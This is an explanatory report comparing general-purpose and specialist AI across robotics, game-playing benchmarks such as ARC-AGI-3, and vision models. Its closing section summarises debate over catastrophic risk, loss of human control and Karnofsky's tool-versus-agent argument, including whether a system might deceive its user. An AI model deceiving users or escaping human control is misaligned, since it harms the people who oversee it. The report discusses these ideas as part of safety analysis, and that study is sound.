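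Speed is the strongest argument for keeping specialist models. On RoboDojo, the standard step limits allow between 8 and 76 seconds of robot movement, but Cai and colleagues measured an average of 55 minutes of computation per attempt. Even at the longest limit, that is about 43 minutes of computation for every minute of movement. On the real humanoid, Astra spent about 90% of each run thinking, and a single manipulation trial took more than an hour. Faster chips and shorter reasoning could narrow this gap, but for now a robot still needs a fast controller for tasks such as catching a falling cup.

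Cost points in the same direction for repetitive work. Cai and colleagues estimate that a million tokens cost about a dollar. On one set of LIBERO tasks that Astra almost always completes, each attempt uses about a million tokens and takes nearly an hour. A dollar may be a reasonable price for an unusual job, but not for moving one plate among thousands. Higher success rates can also cost more than they save. Dividing Wang and colleagues' cost per attempt by the success rate gives

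$$\frac{\$3.76}{0.271}\approx\$14\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\$12.53}{0.433}\approx\$29$$

for each completed task, first with the full image history and then with all the improvements. These are rough lower estimates, because the researchers measured costs on a subset of the attempts and assumed the cheapest token prices.

General models may also make their own specialists. Zhang and colleagues asked Astra to write a program that plays a piano with two simulated hands, sending new commands to the joints every 0.05 seconds. Writing the program in advance solved Astra's speed problem. After 33 tries at "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", the program scored 0.902 out of 1 on a measure of correct notes, compared with 0.886 for a reference performance learned by reinforcement learning. But the program was narrow, and its score fell to 0.683 when the researchers moved the same tune up two semitones.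 Astra's best program for an excerpt from a Chopin nocturne scored only 0.599.

For now, the evidence favours dividing the work between general-purpose and specialist models when a job is fast, delicate or highly repetitive. Astra can already move rigid objects on a table without a specialist model when speed doesn't matter. Which reading proves right in the longer run depends on whether pairing a frontier model with a specialist still helps once the frontier model is faster and more precise.

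Most current benchmarks stop the clock while a model thinks, so they cannot measure whether it can act in time. Cai and colleagues built a simulated apartment in which the clock keeps running. While cooking breakfast there, Astra saw that an egg had set and correctly decided to turn off the burner. But the burner was not off until about 90 seconds after the egg had set, and by then the egg was charred.

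## Whether game-playing agents can handle games they have never seen

Games allow a stricter test of generality than kitchens and factories do. A designer can invent rules that exist nowhere else, software records exactly how far a player gets, and developers can leave a whole game out of a model's training data. A good result is stronger or weaker evidence of generality depending on what the agent started with.

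| Kind of test | What the agent has before it starts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trained game | Recordings of that game, or practice in it | Gato playing Atari games |
| Held-out game of a familiar kind | Experience of similar games, and usually a stated task | Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 in a new survival game |
| New game with its rules | A complete formal description of the rules and the goal | General game playing competitions |
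| New game without its rules | Only the screen and the controls | ARC-AGI-3 |

AlphaGo and Gato both played games they had been trained on. An agent that succeeds at an unfamiliar game without being told the rules provides much better evidence of generality, because it has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning.

### Games that come with their rules

Researchers were building programs to play unfamiliar games long before language models existed, in a field they called general game playing. Sacré (2025) explains in *Scalable Board Expansion within a General Game System* that such a program receives the rules of a new game in a formal language just before playing and must choose its moves within a time limit.

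Stanford University ran an international competition for game-playing programs from 2005 to 2016. ClunePlayer, the first winner, built a simplified model of each game from its rules and used the model to judge positions. CadiaPlayer, which won in 2007, 2008 and 2012, simulated games from the current position and used the results to choose a move. This method needs little built-in knowledge of strategy, but it needs the rules because a program can't simulate a game without knowing which moves are legal.

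CadiaPlayer could in principle play any number of games written in the competition's language, so by that count alone it was more general than Gato. But it couldn't read a rulebook in English or recognise a chessboard in a photograph, so few people would call it close to general AI.

Later competitions widened the range of games. General Video Game AI tested programs on video games that entrants had not seen. Since 2022, researchers have also held competitions on Ludii, a system that describes board games from many cultures and periods in a more readable language.

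### From the screen to the keyboard

Today's generalist game-playing agents work from the screen, as people do, taking images as input and returning key presses, mouse movements or gamepad commands. Because the same controls work in thousands of games, developers can train an agent on recordings from all of them, and the agent can at least attempt a game its developers never considered.

SIMA 2 is built on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Google's general-purpose model. The SIMA Team (*SIMA 2*, 2025) trained it further on recordings of people playing in ten environments, including seven commercial games such as No Man's Sky and Valheim. In some sessions one person gave instructions and another carried them out, so that each instruction came before the action it caused. A larger Gemini model added written reasoning and dialogue to a small selection of recordings. The team then trained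 the agent by reinforcement learning on tasks whose results software could check.

SIMA 2 receives recent frames from the game and an instruction such as "gather wood". It writes its next actions as text, which other software converts into keystrokes and mouse commands. On tasks in its training games, it succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and nearly as often as experienced players under the same time limits. Some of these limits were as short as three seconds, and the players did better without time limits.

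The SIMA Team measured success rates in two of the games it had kept out of training: ASKA, in which the player builds a Viking village, and Minecraft, where the team used 50 kinds of task. SIMA 2's success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than SIMA 1's in each game. SIMA 2 completed 26 of the 50 kinds of Minecraft task, while SIMA 1 completed two. ASKA is the better test because it first went on sale in June 2024, whereas Minecraft is so widely discussed online that Gemini had already learned a lot about it. But ASKA involves gathering, crafting and fighting, all of which SIMA 2 had trained on in other games.

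People new to these games succeeded in roughly 32% of attempts at a sample of the ASKA tasks and 19% at a sample of the Minecraft tasks. The team concluded that SIMA 2 was approaching the level of a first-time player. However, it counted only people's first attempts, because players learned how a game worked within two or three tasks. The comparison therefore excludes the rapid learning that Chollet treats as the core of intelligence.

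SIMA 2 can also improve with practice, though more slowly. One Gemini model proposes tasks in ASKA, SIMA 2 attempts them, and another Gemini model watches the video and gives a score from 0 to 100. The team then trains SIMA 2 on the scored attempts. At first SIMA 2 reached the pass mark of 50 on less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds it passed them all, and its average score was higher than experienced players'. Gemini supplied both the training scores and the final scores, so SIMA 2 may partly have learned what earns high scores from Gemini. A separate trial, in which a person gave the instructions, is stronger evidence. A version that had practised in this way built a shelter within an hour, progressing much further than the original SIMA 2.

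This specialised training was necessary, but it weakened other skills. Without it, Gemini Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of tasks in the training games and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%. After it, SIMA 2 scored lower than the original model, with relative drops of 8.4% on a coding test, 15.4% on competition mathematics and 19.5% on graduate-level science. The SIMA Team calls these losses modest, but they are another case of negative transfer. SIMA 2 also struggled with combat, precise movements and long tasks, and could remember only a short stretch of play.

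ByteDance Seed's *Game-TARS* (2025) describes an agent with a simpler set of basic actions. It can move the mouse by a given distance, click a button or press keys. It trained on more than 500 billion tokens, which covered over 20,000 hours of play as well as captioned images, programming and ordinary computer use. Many of the players thought aloud, and the researchers transcribed their speech and matched it to their actions so the model could learn when to reason as well as which key to press.

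Recordings of play are very repetitive. In over 90% of time steps, the player simply continues the previous action, so a model could predict most of the data correctly by never changing what it does. The researchers therefore gave the $k$th consecutive step of the same action a training weight of

$$\omega_k=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k-1}$$

If a player holds down a key for five steps, those steps have a total weight of about 1.94 instead of 5. A switch to a different action has a full weight of 1, so it counts for much more in training.

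Game-TARS did well in four browser games that were absent from its training. A small version of the model came close to the best result among at least four newcomers to each game in most of the games, and beat it in a jumping game and a flying game. But the researchers had told the model the basic rules, taken its best result from at least five runs, and paused the games while it computed, which matters a great deal when 20 seconds of quick reactions decide the score.

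In Minecraft, Game-TARS succeeded in 72% of exploration and interaction tasks, compared with 42% for the best earlier agent. It succeeded in 55% of menu tasks, compared with 37%, and 66% of fights, compared with 32%. The tasks and starting positions were new, but Minecraft itself was in the training data.

Adding 200 billion tokens from other games raised Game-TARS's Minecraft success rate from 42% to 65%. Adding non-game data, such as captioned images, raised it to 72%. This suggests that training on varied data helps, but more data also meant more computation, so some of the improvement may not be due to transfer.

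Reasoning did not help Game-TARS in every game. A version that reasoned heavily scored 986 in 2048, a number puzzle, compared with 445 for a version that didn't reason. In a shooting game, heavy reasoning lowered the score from 13.2 to 7.2. A version trained to reason only at useful moments came close to the better result in each game, scoring 924 in 2048 and 11.5 in the shooting game.

NVIDIA's NitroGen, released in January 2026, does not use language. Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) built its training data from gameplay videos in which players display a picture of their gamepad on the screen, with the pressed buttons lit up. They trained a separate network to read these pictures, and it identified the buttons correctly in 96% of frames. This gave them 40,000 hours of labelled play from more than 1,000 games without hiring anyone to play. They hid the gamepad pictures when training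 NitroGen so that it could not simply copy the buttons shown.

NitroGen takes a single frame and produces the next 16 gamepad actions. Its design comes from GR00T N1, NVIDIA's model for humanoid robots. To test transfer, Magne and colleagues trained NitroGen on all the games but one, then fine-tuned it on the missing game. They compared it with an identical network trained from scratch on the missing game, with the same recordings and amount of computation as the fine-tuning. Because NitroGen trained on the missing game before the final test, the experiment measured how well earlier experience helps an agent learn a game.

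When agents learned a three-dimensional role-playing game from 30 hours of recordings, earlier training improved their success rate by up to 52% in combat, by 25% in navigation and by only 5% in tasks specific to that game. These are relative improvements, so a rise from 25% to 38% would count as 52%. Across different amounts of data, the average improvement was 25% in the role-playing game and 10% in a game of a less familiar type. The results come from only two games, but the pattern makes sense because dodging and aiming are similar in many action games, while an agent has to learn an unusual rule in the game that uses it.

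NitroGen can't follow instructions or plan far ahead, because it reacts only to the current frame. Its training data also contain few strategy games, where planning matters most. Magne and colleagues froze each game while the model computed its next move, so they haven't shown that it can play in real time.

### ARC-AGI-3 and games without instructions

SIMA 2 and Game-TARS were told what to do in their held-out games, but in ARC-AGI-3, introduced in March 2026, the player must also work out the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a collection of short games, each with several levels. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and has at most five keys, an undo action and the ability to select a cell. The standard prompt tells a model that it is playing a game and should try to win, but not what winning involves.

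The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial. Later levels combine what the player has learned. For example, a player who has discovered that one object pushes another might have to use this to open a path. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols such as keys, and relied on ideas that people grasp very early in life, such as that objects persist and can collide. The games are turn-based, so nothing moves until the player acts.

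The designers also had a test for whether two games were really different. If one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. This resembles how Chollet, who designed the benchmark, uses program length to measure how much prior knowledge helps with a new task.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered only games that at least two of the ten completed. ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule, so it does not mean that a typical person can solve them all.

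The score depends on the number of actions. For level $l$, let $h_l$ be the human baseline, roughly the number of actions taken by a middling performer among the people who finished the level, and let $a_l$ be the number the AI took. The level score is

$$S_l=\min\left(1.15,\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

and an unfinished level scores 0. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline therefore earns 25%, and taking ten times as many would earn 1%. The limit of 1.15 prevents a lucky shortcut from dominating the result. In a game with five levels, the levels have weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

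Suppose an agent finishes the first three levels with twice as many actions as the baseline, then gets stuck. Its score for the game is

$$\frac{(1+2+3)\times 25\%}{15}=10\%$$

If it had matched the human baseline on those levels, it would have scored 40%. The scoring counts only moves in the game as actions, not reasoning or calculation.

The best scores on ARC Prize's semi-private set of 55 games, which it reserves for testing commercial models, rose rapidly in 2026. The March figure includes a revision ARC Prize made in April.

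| Month | Model and set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, harness with OpenAI's context management | 99.9% |

For games with five levels, a score of 0.50% is equivalent to finishing only the tutorial, at human speed, in about four of the 55 games and nothing in the others. Six months later, Astra had two scores, and even the lower one was above 60%.

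A score of 62.7% is hard to interpret because squaring the ratio makes a slow player's score resemble that of a player who fails. An agent could get 62.7% by finishing every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, or by playing most levels perfectly and failing the rest. A user would care a lot about which of these the agent did.

### Two scores for the same model

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the two September scores came from different harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

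Suppose Astra concludes on its tenth move that blue blocks are keys. With the Standard harness, it has to write this down or risk having to work it out again, whereas with the Provider Adapter, the software keeps the reasoning behind that conclusion. Astra has the same weights in both cases and receives no hints about the game.

The better result also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning setting was "none". On runs that succeeded with both harnesses, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.66 times as fast. With reasoning off, there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the benefit probably comes from keeping a fuller record of the game.

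On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8%. The adapter can't explain this eightfold increase. Many people instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which was not a Standard harness score. TNW acknowledges that its launch coverage did the same.

The 37-point gap raises the question of whether generality belongs to the model or to the whole system. The case for the model is that the adapter contains no strategy for these games and only gives Astra access to its own earlier work. People also rely on memory, and nobody would test a person's intelligence by erasing their thoughts after every move. The case for the whole system is that a person's memory is part of the person, while Astra's depends on software that engineers wrote around it. On this view, if the score falls by more than a third without that software, the ability belongs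 to the model and the software together.

The second answer more accurately describes what ARC Prize tested. But some systems depend on their harness more than others. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that researchers built around a few of the public games and then tried on others. In a version of one game, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%. In another, the model scored 0.0% with or without it. The harness supplied strategies that suited some games, so its designers' ingenuity accounts for much of the 97.1%.

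For this reason, ARC Prize planned to keep specially engineered harnesses off its official leaderboard. It also expected the most general ideas to end up in commercial models. For example, outside researchers first used prompts to make language models reason step by step, and OpenAI later built such reasoning into its o1 model. If the boundary between model and harness depends on where a company puts its code, it can move without changing what the two can do together.

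A better test is whether a harness helps with tasks its designers did not have in mind. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) ran an agent based on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on a set of mazes, practical computing tasks and ARC-AGI-3. He used the same code, prompts and tools for all three. He then changed one instruction to encourage the agent to stop and report when it was struggling. A simple program would then restart it with a reminder of the goal but no advice.

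This change raised the average ARC-AGI-3 score by 1.37 to 7.29 percentage points, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. It also improved maze results in seven of eight comparisons, but results on the computing tasks changed only slightly and in mixed directions. The agents used more tokens with the change, so some of the gains may reflect more computation.

An agent with controls designed for ARC-AGI-3 still did better than the general agent. Rodionov added one of those controls, a script that restarted a level after a loss, to the general agent, which closed between 34% and 60% of the gap. The script gave the agent no new information, because its instructions already explained when to restart, but the agent had not used them well.

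Rodionov's agent also had trouble learning from practice. In one experiment, it completed seven tutorial mazes before the real one. The tutorials made the agent perform worse when it ran on GPT-5.5. When it ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, they helped at one reasoning setting and had mixed effects at a higher one.

These results support judging the generality of the whole system, provided that evaluators don't change it between tasks. OpenAI's adapter seems closer to a general memory than to a set of game strategies. To test this, researchers would need to run Astra with and without the adapter on very different long tasks and see whether the adapter still helps.

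### Why ARC Prize does not call the result AGI

Greg Kamradt, president of ARC Prize, said in OpenAI's launch announcement that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". He based this on Astra beating the human baseline on 96% of levels. That figure almost certainly comes from the adapter runs, because an agent that beat the baseline on 96% of all levels would score above 90%.

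Matching humans on the benchmark would show much less than AGI, which *ARC-AGI-3* defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The benchmark's games cover a small selection of those skills. They leave out language and most everyday knowledge, and they are designed so that a person can finish each one in about 20 minutes. They also have clear endings, whereas a person starting a company or caring for a patient may never know for certain that they have succeeded.

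ARC Prize sees its tests as ways to expose the remaining gap between AI and people. A low score can reveal a missing ability, but an AI that scores well could still lack abilities that the test doesn't reveal.

A model may also do well because its developer trained it on very similar games. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened, perhaps unintentionally, with its two earlier tests, which used grids of numbers to represent colours. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning included the correct colours for those numbers, although the prompt did not include the code. The private ARC-AGI-3 games are deliberately unlike the 25 public ones, which makes this kind of preparation harder. Even with a private test set, though, a company could generate huge numbers of similar games for training.

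The test also measures efficiency only by counting actions, so thinking time doesn't affect the score. The $19,000 run cost about $340 per game. ARC Prize chose to count actions because they give people and machines a common measure, though it acknowledges that time and computation are resources too. An agent that studied each move for ten minutes could get full marks in these games but be too slow to play one that requires quick reactions.

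Learning almost any new video game, one of Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks, would often require an agent to work out the goals for itself while acting under time limits. SIMA 2 acts under time limits but is given its tasks in words, while Astra worked out the goals for itself in games that waited for its next move.

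## Whether one model can replace specialist vision systems

An agent that plays a game from the screen has to interpret images before it can choose what to do. Computer vision researchers long divided image interpretation into separate tasks and built a network for each. Recognition networks named the main object in a photograph, detection networks drew a box around each object, and segmentation networks marked which pixels belonged to each object. Other networks estimated the distance to what each pixel showed (depth) or followed objects through a video (tracking).

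These divisions are weakening because general models now attempt vision tasks that nobody deliberately trained them for, and specialist systems accept a much wider range of requests than they used to.

Researchers usually score segmentation by how well the model's outline overlaps with the correct one:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\text{pixels inside both outlines}}{\text{pixels inside either outline}}$$

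IoU stands for "intersection over union". If a model marks 100 pixels, the object covers 100 pixels, and 80 pixels are in both, the score is 80/120, or about 0.67. Some studies multiply the result by 100.

### Asking a video generator to find objects

Google DeepMind's Veo 3 makes short videos from a starting image and a written prompt. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) used it to solve vision tasks without changing its weights. They supplied a picture as the first frame, wrote a prompt describing a video in which the answer would gradually appear, and read the answer from a later frame.

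To segment a photograph, the researchers asked the model to turn each object a different flat colour while fading the background to green. To detect edges, they asked it to turn the edges into black outlines and fade out the objects. To solve a maze, they asked it to slide a red circle along the white path to a green one, and software checked that the red circle crossed no walls.

Researchers tried 62 tasks informally, generating 12 videos for each, and measured performance on seven. The table gives Veo 3's best results from ten attempts on four of those seven.

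| Task | Veo 3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Edge detection | 0.77 | 0.90 for a specialist |
| Segmentation of one to three large objects | 0.74 | 0.73 for Nano Banana, Google's image generator |
| Lining up all the animals in a picture | 93% | About chance for Veo 2 |
| Mazes on a 5 × 5 grid | 78% | 14% for Veo 2 |

Veo 3 also did worse at segmentation than Meta's specialist model, Segment Anything 2. Its improvement over Veo 2 is large given that Google released the two models about half a year apart.

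The segmentation score of 0.74 comes from the best frame across ten attempts, and the best attempt can be much better than a typical one. Each video has 192 frames, so the researchers chose from about 1,920. They could pick the best frame because they had the correct answer, which an ordinary user would not have. They therefore also scored the last frame, which is easy to find but can be worse because Veo often keeps animating a scene after finishing the task.

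Mazes are different because software can recognise a valid path without knowing the answer in advance. Ten tries are then a reasonable allowance, but they still say little about reliability. If all the mazes were equally hard and the attempts independent, a success rate of only 14% per attempt would be enough to solve 78% of the mazes within ten tries:

$$1-(1-0.14)^{10}\approx 0.78$$

If Veo 3 instead always solved some mazes and never solved the others, its success rate per attempt would be 78%.

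The prompt also made a large difference. Asking for a white background instead of a green one lowered the segmentation score to 0.66. On a task that required completing random patterns symmetrically, the best prompt scored 64 percentage points higher than the worst on the first attempt. Wiedemer and colleagues reasonably conclude that their scores are a lower bound on what Veo 3 can do. But some failures look more systematic. In visual analogies that required reflecting or rotating an object, Veo 3 did worse than random guessing.

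Veo 3 may not have produced every answer by itself, because Google's service first passes the prompt through a language model that can rewrite it. The researchers think it probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. The language model is less likely to have solved the mazes, since Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve them from the images alone.

Wiedemer and colleagues expect video models to replace most specialist vision models once they are cheap and reliable enough, just as language models replaced specialist text programs. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) reports that other researchers have since found that video models could outline anatomical structures in CT scans.

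### Image generators against specialists

Di, Wang and Xie (2026), in *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?*, criticise the video study for not comparing its model with specialists on public benchmarks. This is a little harsh, since the study gave a specialist's score for edge detection, though it didn't compare them across many tasks. They ran image generators and specialists on the same 500 sampled images from each of 11 benchmarks. The generators had to paint the requested object white and everything else black, or draw a depth map in shades of grey. Fixed software then converted the pictures into scores.

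| Test | Best image generator | Best specialist system |
|---|---|---|
| Outlining a described object in a photograph | 70.7 | 79.4 |
| Outlining an object described indirectly | 70.3 | 62.5 |
| Outlining objects in paintings | 82.5 | 75.5 |
| Outlining objects in manga | 55.9 | 18.0 |
| Depth error in indoor scenes (lower is better) | 11.2% | 4.5% |

The specialists were better on ordinary photographs, though the one that scored 79.4 had trained on that benchmark. The generators were much better on manga, which looks unlike most photographs labeled for segmentation. They also did well on indirect descriptions, such as "the source of the dairy we eat" for a cow.

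The depth row leaves out Alibaba's Qwen-Edit, whose error was only 5.6%, because its training included examples of depth estimation. Most companies don't disclose their training data, so nobody can confirm that the other generators weren't trained on these tasks too. Di and colleagues use "zero-shot" to mean only that they did no further training themselves. None of the generators could reliably show which way each surface in a scene was facing, although some drew maps that looked convincing.

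A small amount of training can fix many of these weaknesses. In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Nano Banana Pro further on its usual data mixed with a low proportion of vision tasks. The resulting model, Vision Banana, scored 69.9 at labelling the parts of street scenes, compared with 65.2 for Segment Anything 3. On four depth datasets, it averaged 0.929 on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 0.918 for the specialist Depth Anything 3. It also estimated surface directions slightly better than a specialist model and generated images about as well as before.

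These comparisons exclude specialists trained on data from the same benchmark. One such specialist scored 84.2 on the street scenes. Segment Anything 3 scored 54.1 on its own benchmark, while Vision Banana scored 47.5 with help from a small language model. The general model is therefore more competitive in unfamiliar settings than in those where developers have plenty of relevant data.

Later systems appear to confirm that generators can learn specialist skills. *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners* (2026) reports that a video generator trained almost entirely on synthetic data matched or beat several specialists at depth and related tasks. In *Iris-Z*, Cañada and Garabito (2026) claim that their image generator surpasses specialist depth models at sufficient scale. Both papers come from the models' developers, who trained the models for these tasks.

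### What Segment Anything 3 can and cannot do

The first two versions of Segment Anything outlined one object at a time, after a user clicked on it or drew a box around it. Version 3 accepts a short phrase such as "yellow school bus", an example marked in the image, or both. It then outlines every matching object and, in a video, gives each one a label that stays the same from frame to frame (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, *SAM 3*, 2025).

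The model first turns the image and the phrase into vectors and combines them. One part estimates the probability that the object appears anywhere in the image. Another proposes possible locations and estimates how well each matches, assuming the object is present. The final score for location $i$ is

$$P(\text{present})\times P(\text{location } i \text{ matches}\mid\text{present})$$

Suppose a car park contains a yellow lorry but no bus. The lorry might score 0.8 as a match for "school bus", but if the model gives only a 0.05 probability that the image contains any school bus, the final score is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. Separating the two scores helps because recognising a scene depends on the whole image, while locating an object depends on a small part of it.

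For video, a tracker carries the outlines forward to the next frame and matches them with new detections. The detector and tracker share the network that first processes the image, but their later parts are separate because their jobs conflict. The detector has to treat all dogs alike, whereas the tracker has to tell one dog from another. OmniActor uses a similar design to combine phone use with robot control.

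Carion and colleagues trained the model on images labelled with 4 million different phrases. On LVIS, a test with many kinds of object, it scored 48.8 without training on the test's data, compared with 38.5 for the best earlier system. It is far broader than a network with a fixed list of categories, but its developers did not design it for long descriptions or questions that require reasoning. For those, they pair it with a language model that works out which objects it should find.

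Breadth of this kind does not make Segment Anything 3 an agent. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes an agent whose policy bases each action on its task and on everything it has observed and done so far, and whose actions affect what happens next. Segment Anything 3 has a request to fulfil and a memory of earlier frames, and its outlines could be called actions, but the bus drives on in the same way whatever outline the model draws. The model also cannot decide to look for a bus, move the camera or check behind a wall.

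If an engineer connected the vision model to a robot that follows buses, the whole system would be an agent, but the goal and the choice of movements would come from the other parts. Adding another million phrases to the model's vocabulary would make it more useful to the robot but no more autonomous.

### Frontier models on specialist tests

In 2025, general models with image input still performed well below specialist vision systems. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (Ramachandran, Atanov et al., 2025) tested models that could answer only in text. To locate a sheep, for example, the researchers' software divided the image into a grid, asked the model which cells contained part of a sheep, and repeated the process on a smaller area. This raised GPT-4o's detection score from 17.7 to 60.6, but a specialist scored 91.3. At segmentation, GPT-4o scored 44.9 and a specialist scored 65.5.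 The method explained only part of this gap, because the specialist still scored 60.6 when it had to use the same coarse patches.

By September 2026, general models led on some tests. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) compared six frontier models with specialists on 55 benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the six in every row below.

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Specialist |
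|---|---|---|
| Object detection | 89.1 | 78.4 |
| Segmentation | 81.3 | 77.0 |
| Segmentation throughout a video | 84.5 | 91.0 |
| Locating a person's joints | 75.2 | 83.6 |
| Outlining described objects in satellite images | 26.4 | 75.5 |
| Identifying cells and tissue under a microscope | 23.8 | 57.1 |
| Depth error (lower is better) | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Error in 3D reconstruction (lower is better) | 1.40 | 0.61 |

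The detection result is not unique to Astra, since Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max scored 87.0. Astra's lead in segmentation is less certain. The specialist was Segment Anything 3 directed by a language model, and it scored 77.0, the same as Gabeur and colleagues report for that combination on indirect descriptions. If Rasheed and colleagues used the same test, much of Astra's advantage may come from understanding the request. The choice of language model also matters, because Segment Anything 3 scored only 62.5 on this kind of query when Di and colleagues paired it with a smaller one. Rasheed and colleagues' claim that extra reasoning did not close the segmentation gap conflicts with their own table.

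Some of the other comparisons are not with specialists. For example, all six models beat the reference at finding a described object in a 3D scene, but the reference was Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older general model. The frontier models also got some segmentation masks from tools and some depth maps from programs they wrote, rather than producing them all directly.

General models still lose to specialist ones where the output has to be exact or the subject is highly specialised. Astra could often find a cell nucleus but could not reliably identify its type. In a test of restoring damaged images, Astra directed a separate image generator and scored 17.7 decibels, compared with 30.7 for a specialist. The scale is logarithmic, so that gap corresponds to about 20 times the squared error. In one dark photograph of a bowling alley, the restored version looked plausible but had five pins instead of four.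 Such an error could be dangerous in a medical scan.

The gap has clearly narrowed for recognising and locating objects. The evidence that it has narrowed for geometry is weaker. The best general model's depth error was about 1.8 times that of the best specialist in the 2025 study and about 1.4 times in the 2026 study, but the two studies used different images and specialists. Vision Banana's results suggest that suitable training can remove most of general models' deficit in depth estimation.

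Specialist systems' speed and cost are harder for a general model to match. Segment Anything 3 takes 30 milliseconds to process an image on a powerful graphics chip, or 2,000 images a minute. In Di and colleagues' tests, Depth Anything V2 processed 828 images a minute, while the image generator Qwen-Edit processed 1.5 on the same type of chip. A specialist loses this advantage when it needs a language model to interpret each request. With a language model, Segment Anything 3 processed only two or three images a minute, about as many as the image generators.

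Wiedemer and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of running a language model at a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 each year. If image generators followed the same trend, they would close the 552-fold gap between Qwen-Edit and Depth Anything V2 in one to three years, provided specialists did not get faster. But Rasheed and colleagues found that extra reasoning could multiply Astra's costs by up to 13, sometimes for only a small improvement.

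They suggest that general models should interpret requests and plan the work, while specialist models supply exact measurements. The robot experiments supported a similar division for precise or repetitive jobs. But someone with a complicated question about one unusual photograph may already have little need for a specialist model.

### Planning and learning

Vision Banana supports the claim that different abilities can share a common mechanism. One set of weights can draw a street, label its parts and estimate its depth, and the last two skills took only a little extra training. Gabeur and colleagues infer that Nano Banana Pro had already learned most of what it needed for labeling and depth estimation by learning to generate images. That is reasonable if the extra training was too small to teach those tasks from scratch.

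Besides representing a scene, an agent has to decide how to change it, and good perception doesn't guarantee that it can. In the Embodied Agent Arena, Qwen-Max was nearly as good as Astra at spatial questions but completed far fewer manipulation tasks.

Veo 3's maze results are the strongest evidence that a vision model can also plan, because the model has to move a circle along a connected route and avoid dead ends. Wiedemer and colleagues compare the successive video frames to the written steps of a language model's reasoning. Still, Veo 3 is given the whole maze at the start and doesn't have to act on the route it generates. A robot in a building, by contrast, may find a locked door that was not on its map and have to change its plan.

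This kind of test also involves little learning. Veo 3 makes each of its ten attempts with the same weights and no record of its earlier failures, so earlier attempts can't improve later ones. A person who had hit a dead end once would know to avoid it the next time.

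## What a disappearing line would change for catastrophic risk

The engineers who build a strong chess program can't predict its next move, but they can be confident that it will only play chess. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) treats this as another way to define narrow AI. A narrow system's results may be unpredictable, but its scope and behaviour are about as predictable as those of ordinary software. A general-purpose system can surprise its developers with its results, the subjects it can handle and the kinds of thing it does.

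Safety arguments have relied on the difference between narrow and general systems. The developers of a narrow system can list the ways it might fail and test for each one. For example, they might check whether a route planner sends lorries under bridges that are too low, but they don't need to check whether it could hack a power station. Nobody knows how many possible failures the developers of a general system would need to test for.

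Arguments about catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of a severe pandemic or a permanent loss of human control over AI, have also relied on a line between tools and agents. A tool supplies information and leaves the action to people. The tool-agent line differs from the one between narrow and general AI, since a self-driving car is a narrow agent and a chatbot that only answers questions is a broad tool.

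### Karnofsky's tool AI

The Singularity Institute, a charity, hoped to make AGI safe by giving it goals in harmony with human values. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought this approach extremely dangerous. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 exceptionally intelligent and experienced people had checked the AI's goals before anyone switched it on, though he admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure.

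Karnofsky thought that a tool would be much safer than an agent, and his model for a tool was Google Maps. It scores possible routes by factors such as distance and traffic and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. He described tools and agents as two short sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating, from existing data, which action would most increase a chosen quantity. A tool then explains the calculation to the user, including the action's likely effects and some alternatives, while an agent carries out the action.

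Karnofsky believed that programmers could separate these steps in nearly all modern software, and so could run even an AGI as a tool. He saw no reason to expect such a tool to deceive its user, because it would have no instruction to maximise anything in the world.

Some people had told Karnofsky that an AI would need to act to gather data. He answered that a tool could treat its data as fixed and explain what else it needed. Another objection was that an AI able to rewrite itself would inevitably become an agent. He replied that programmers could stop the rewriting after a set number of rounds and end up with a better tool. Others expected developers to build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that developers that reckless would probably also ignore any theory of safe goals, so the remedy was to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

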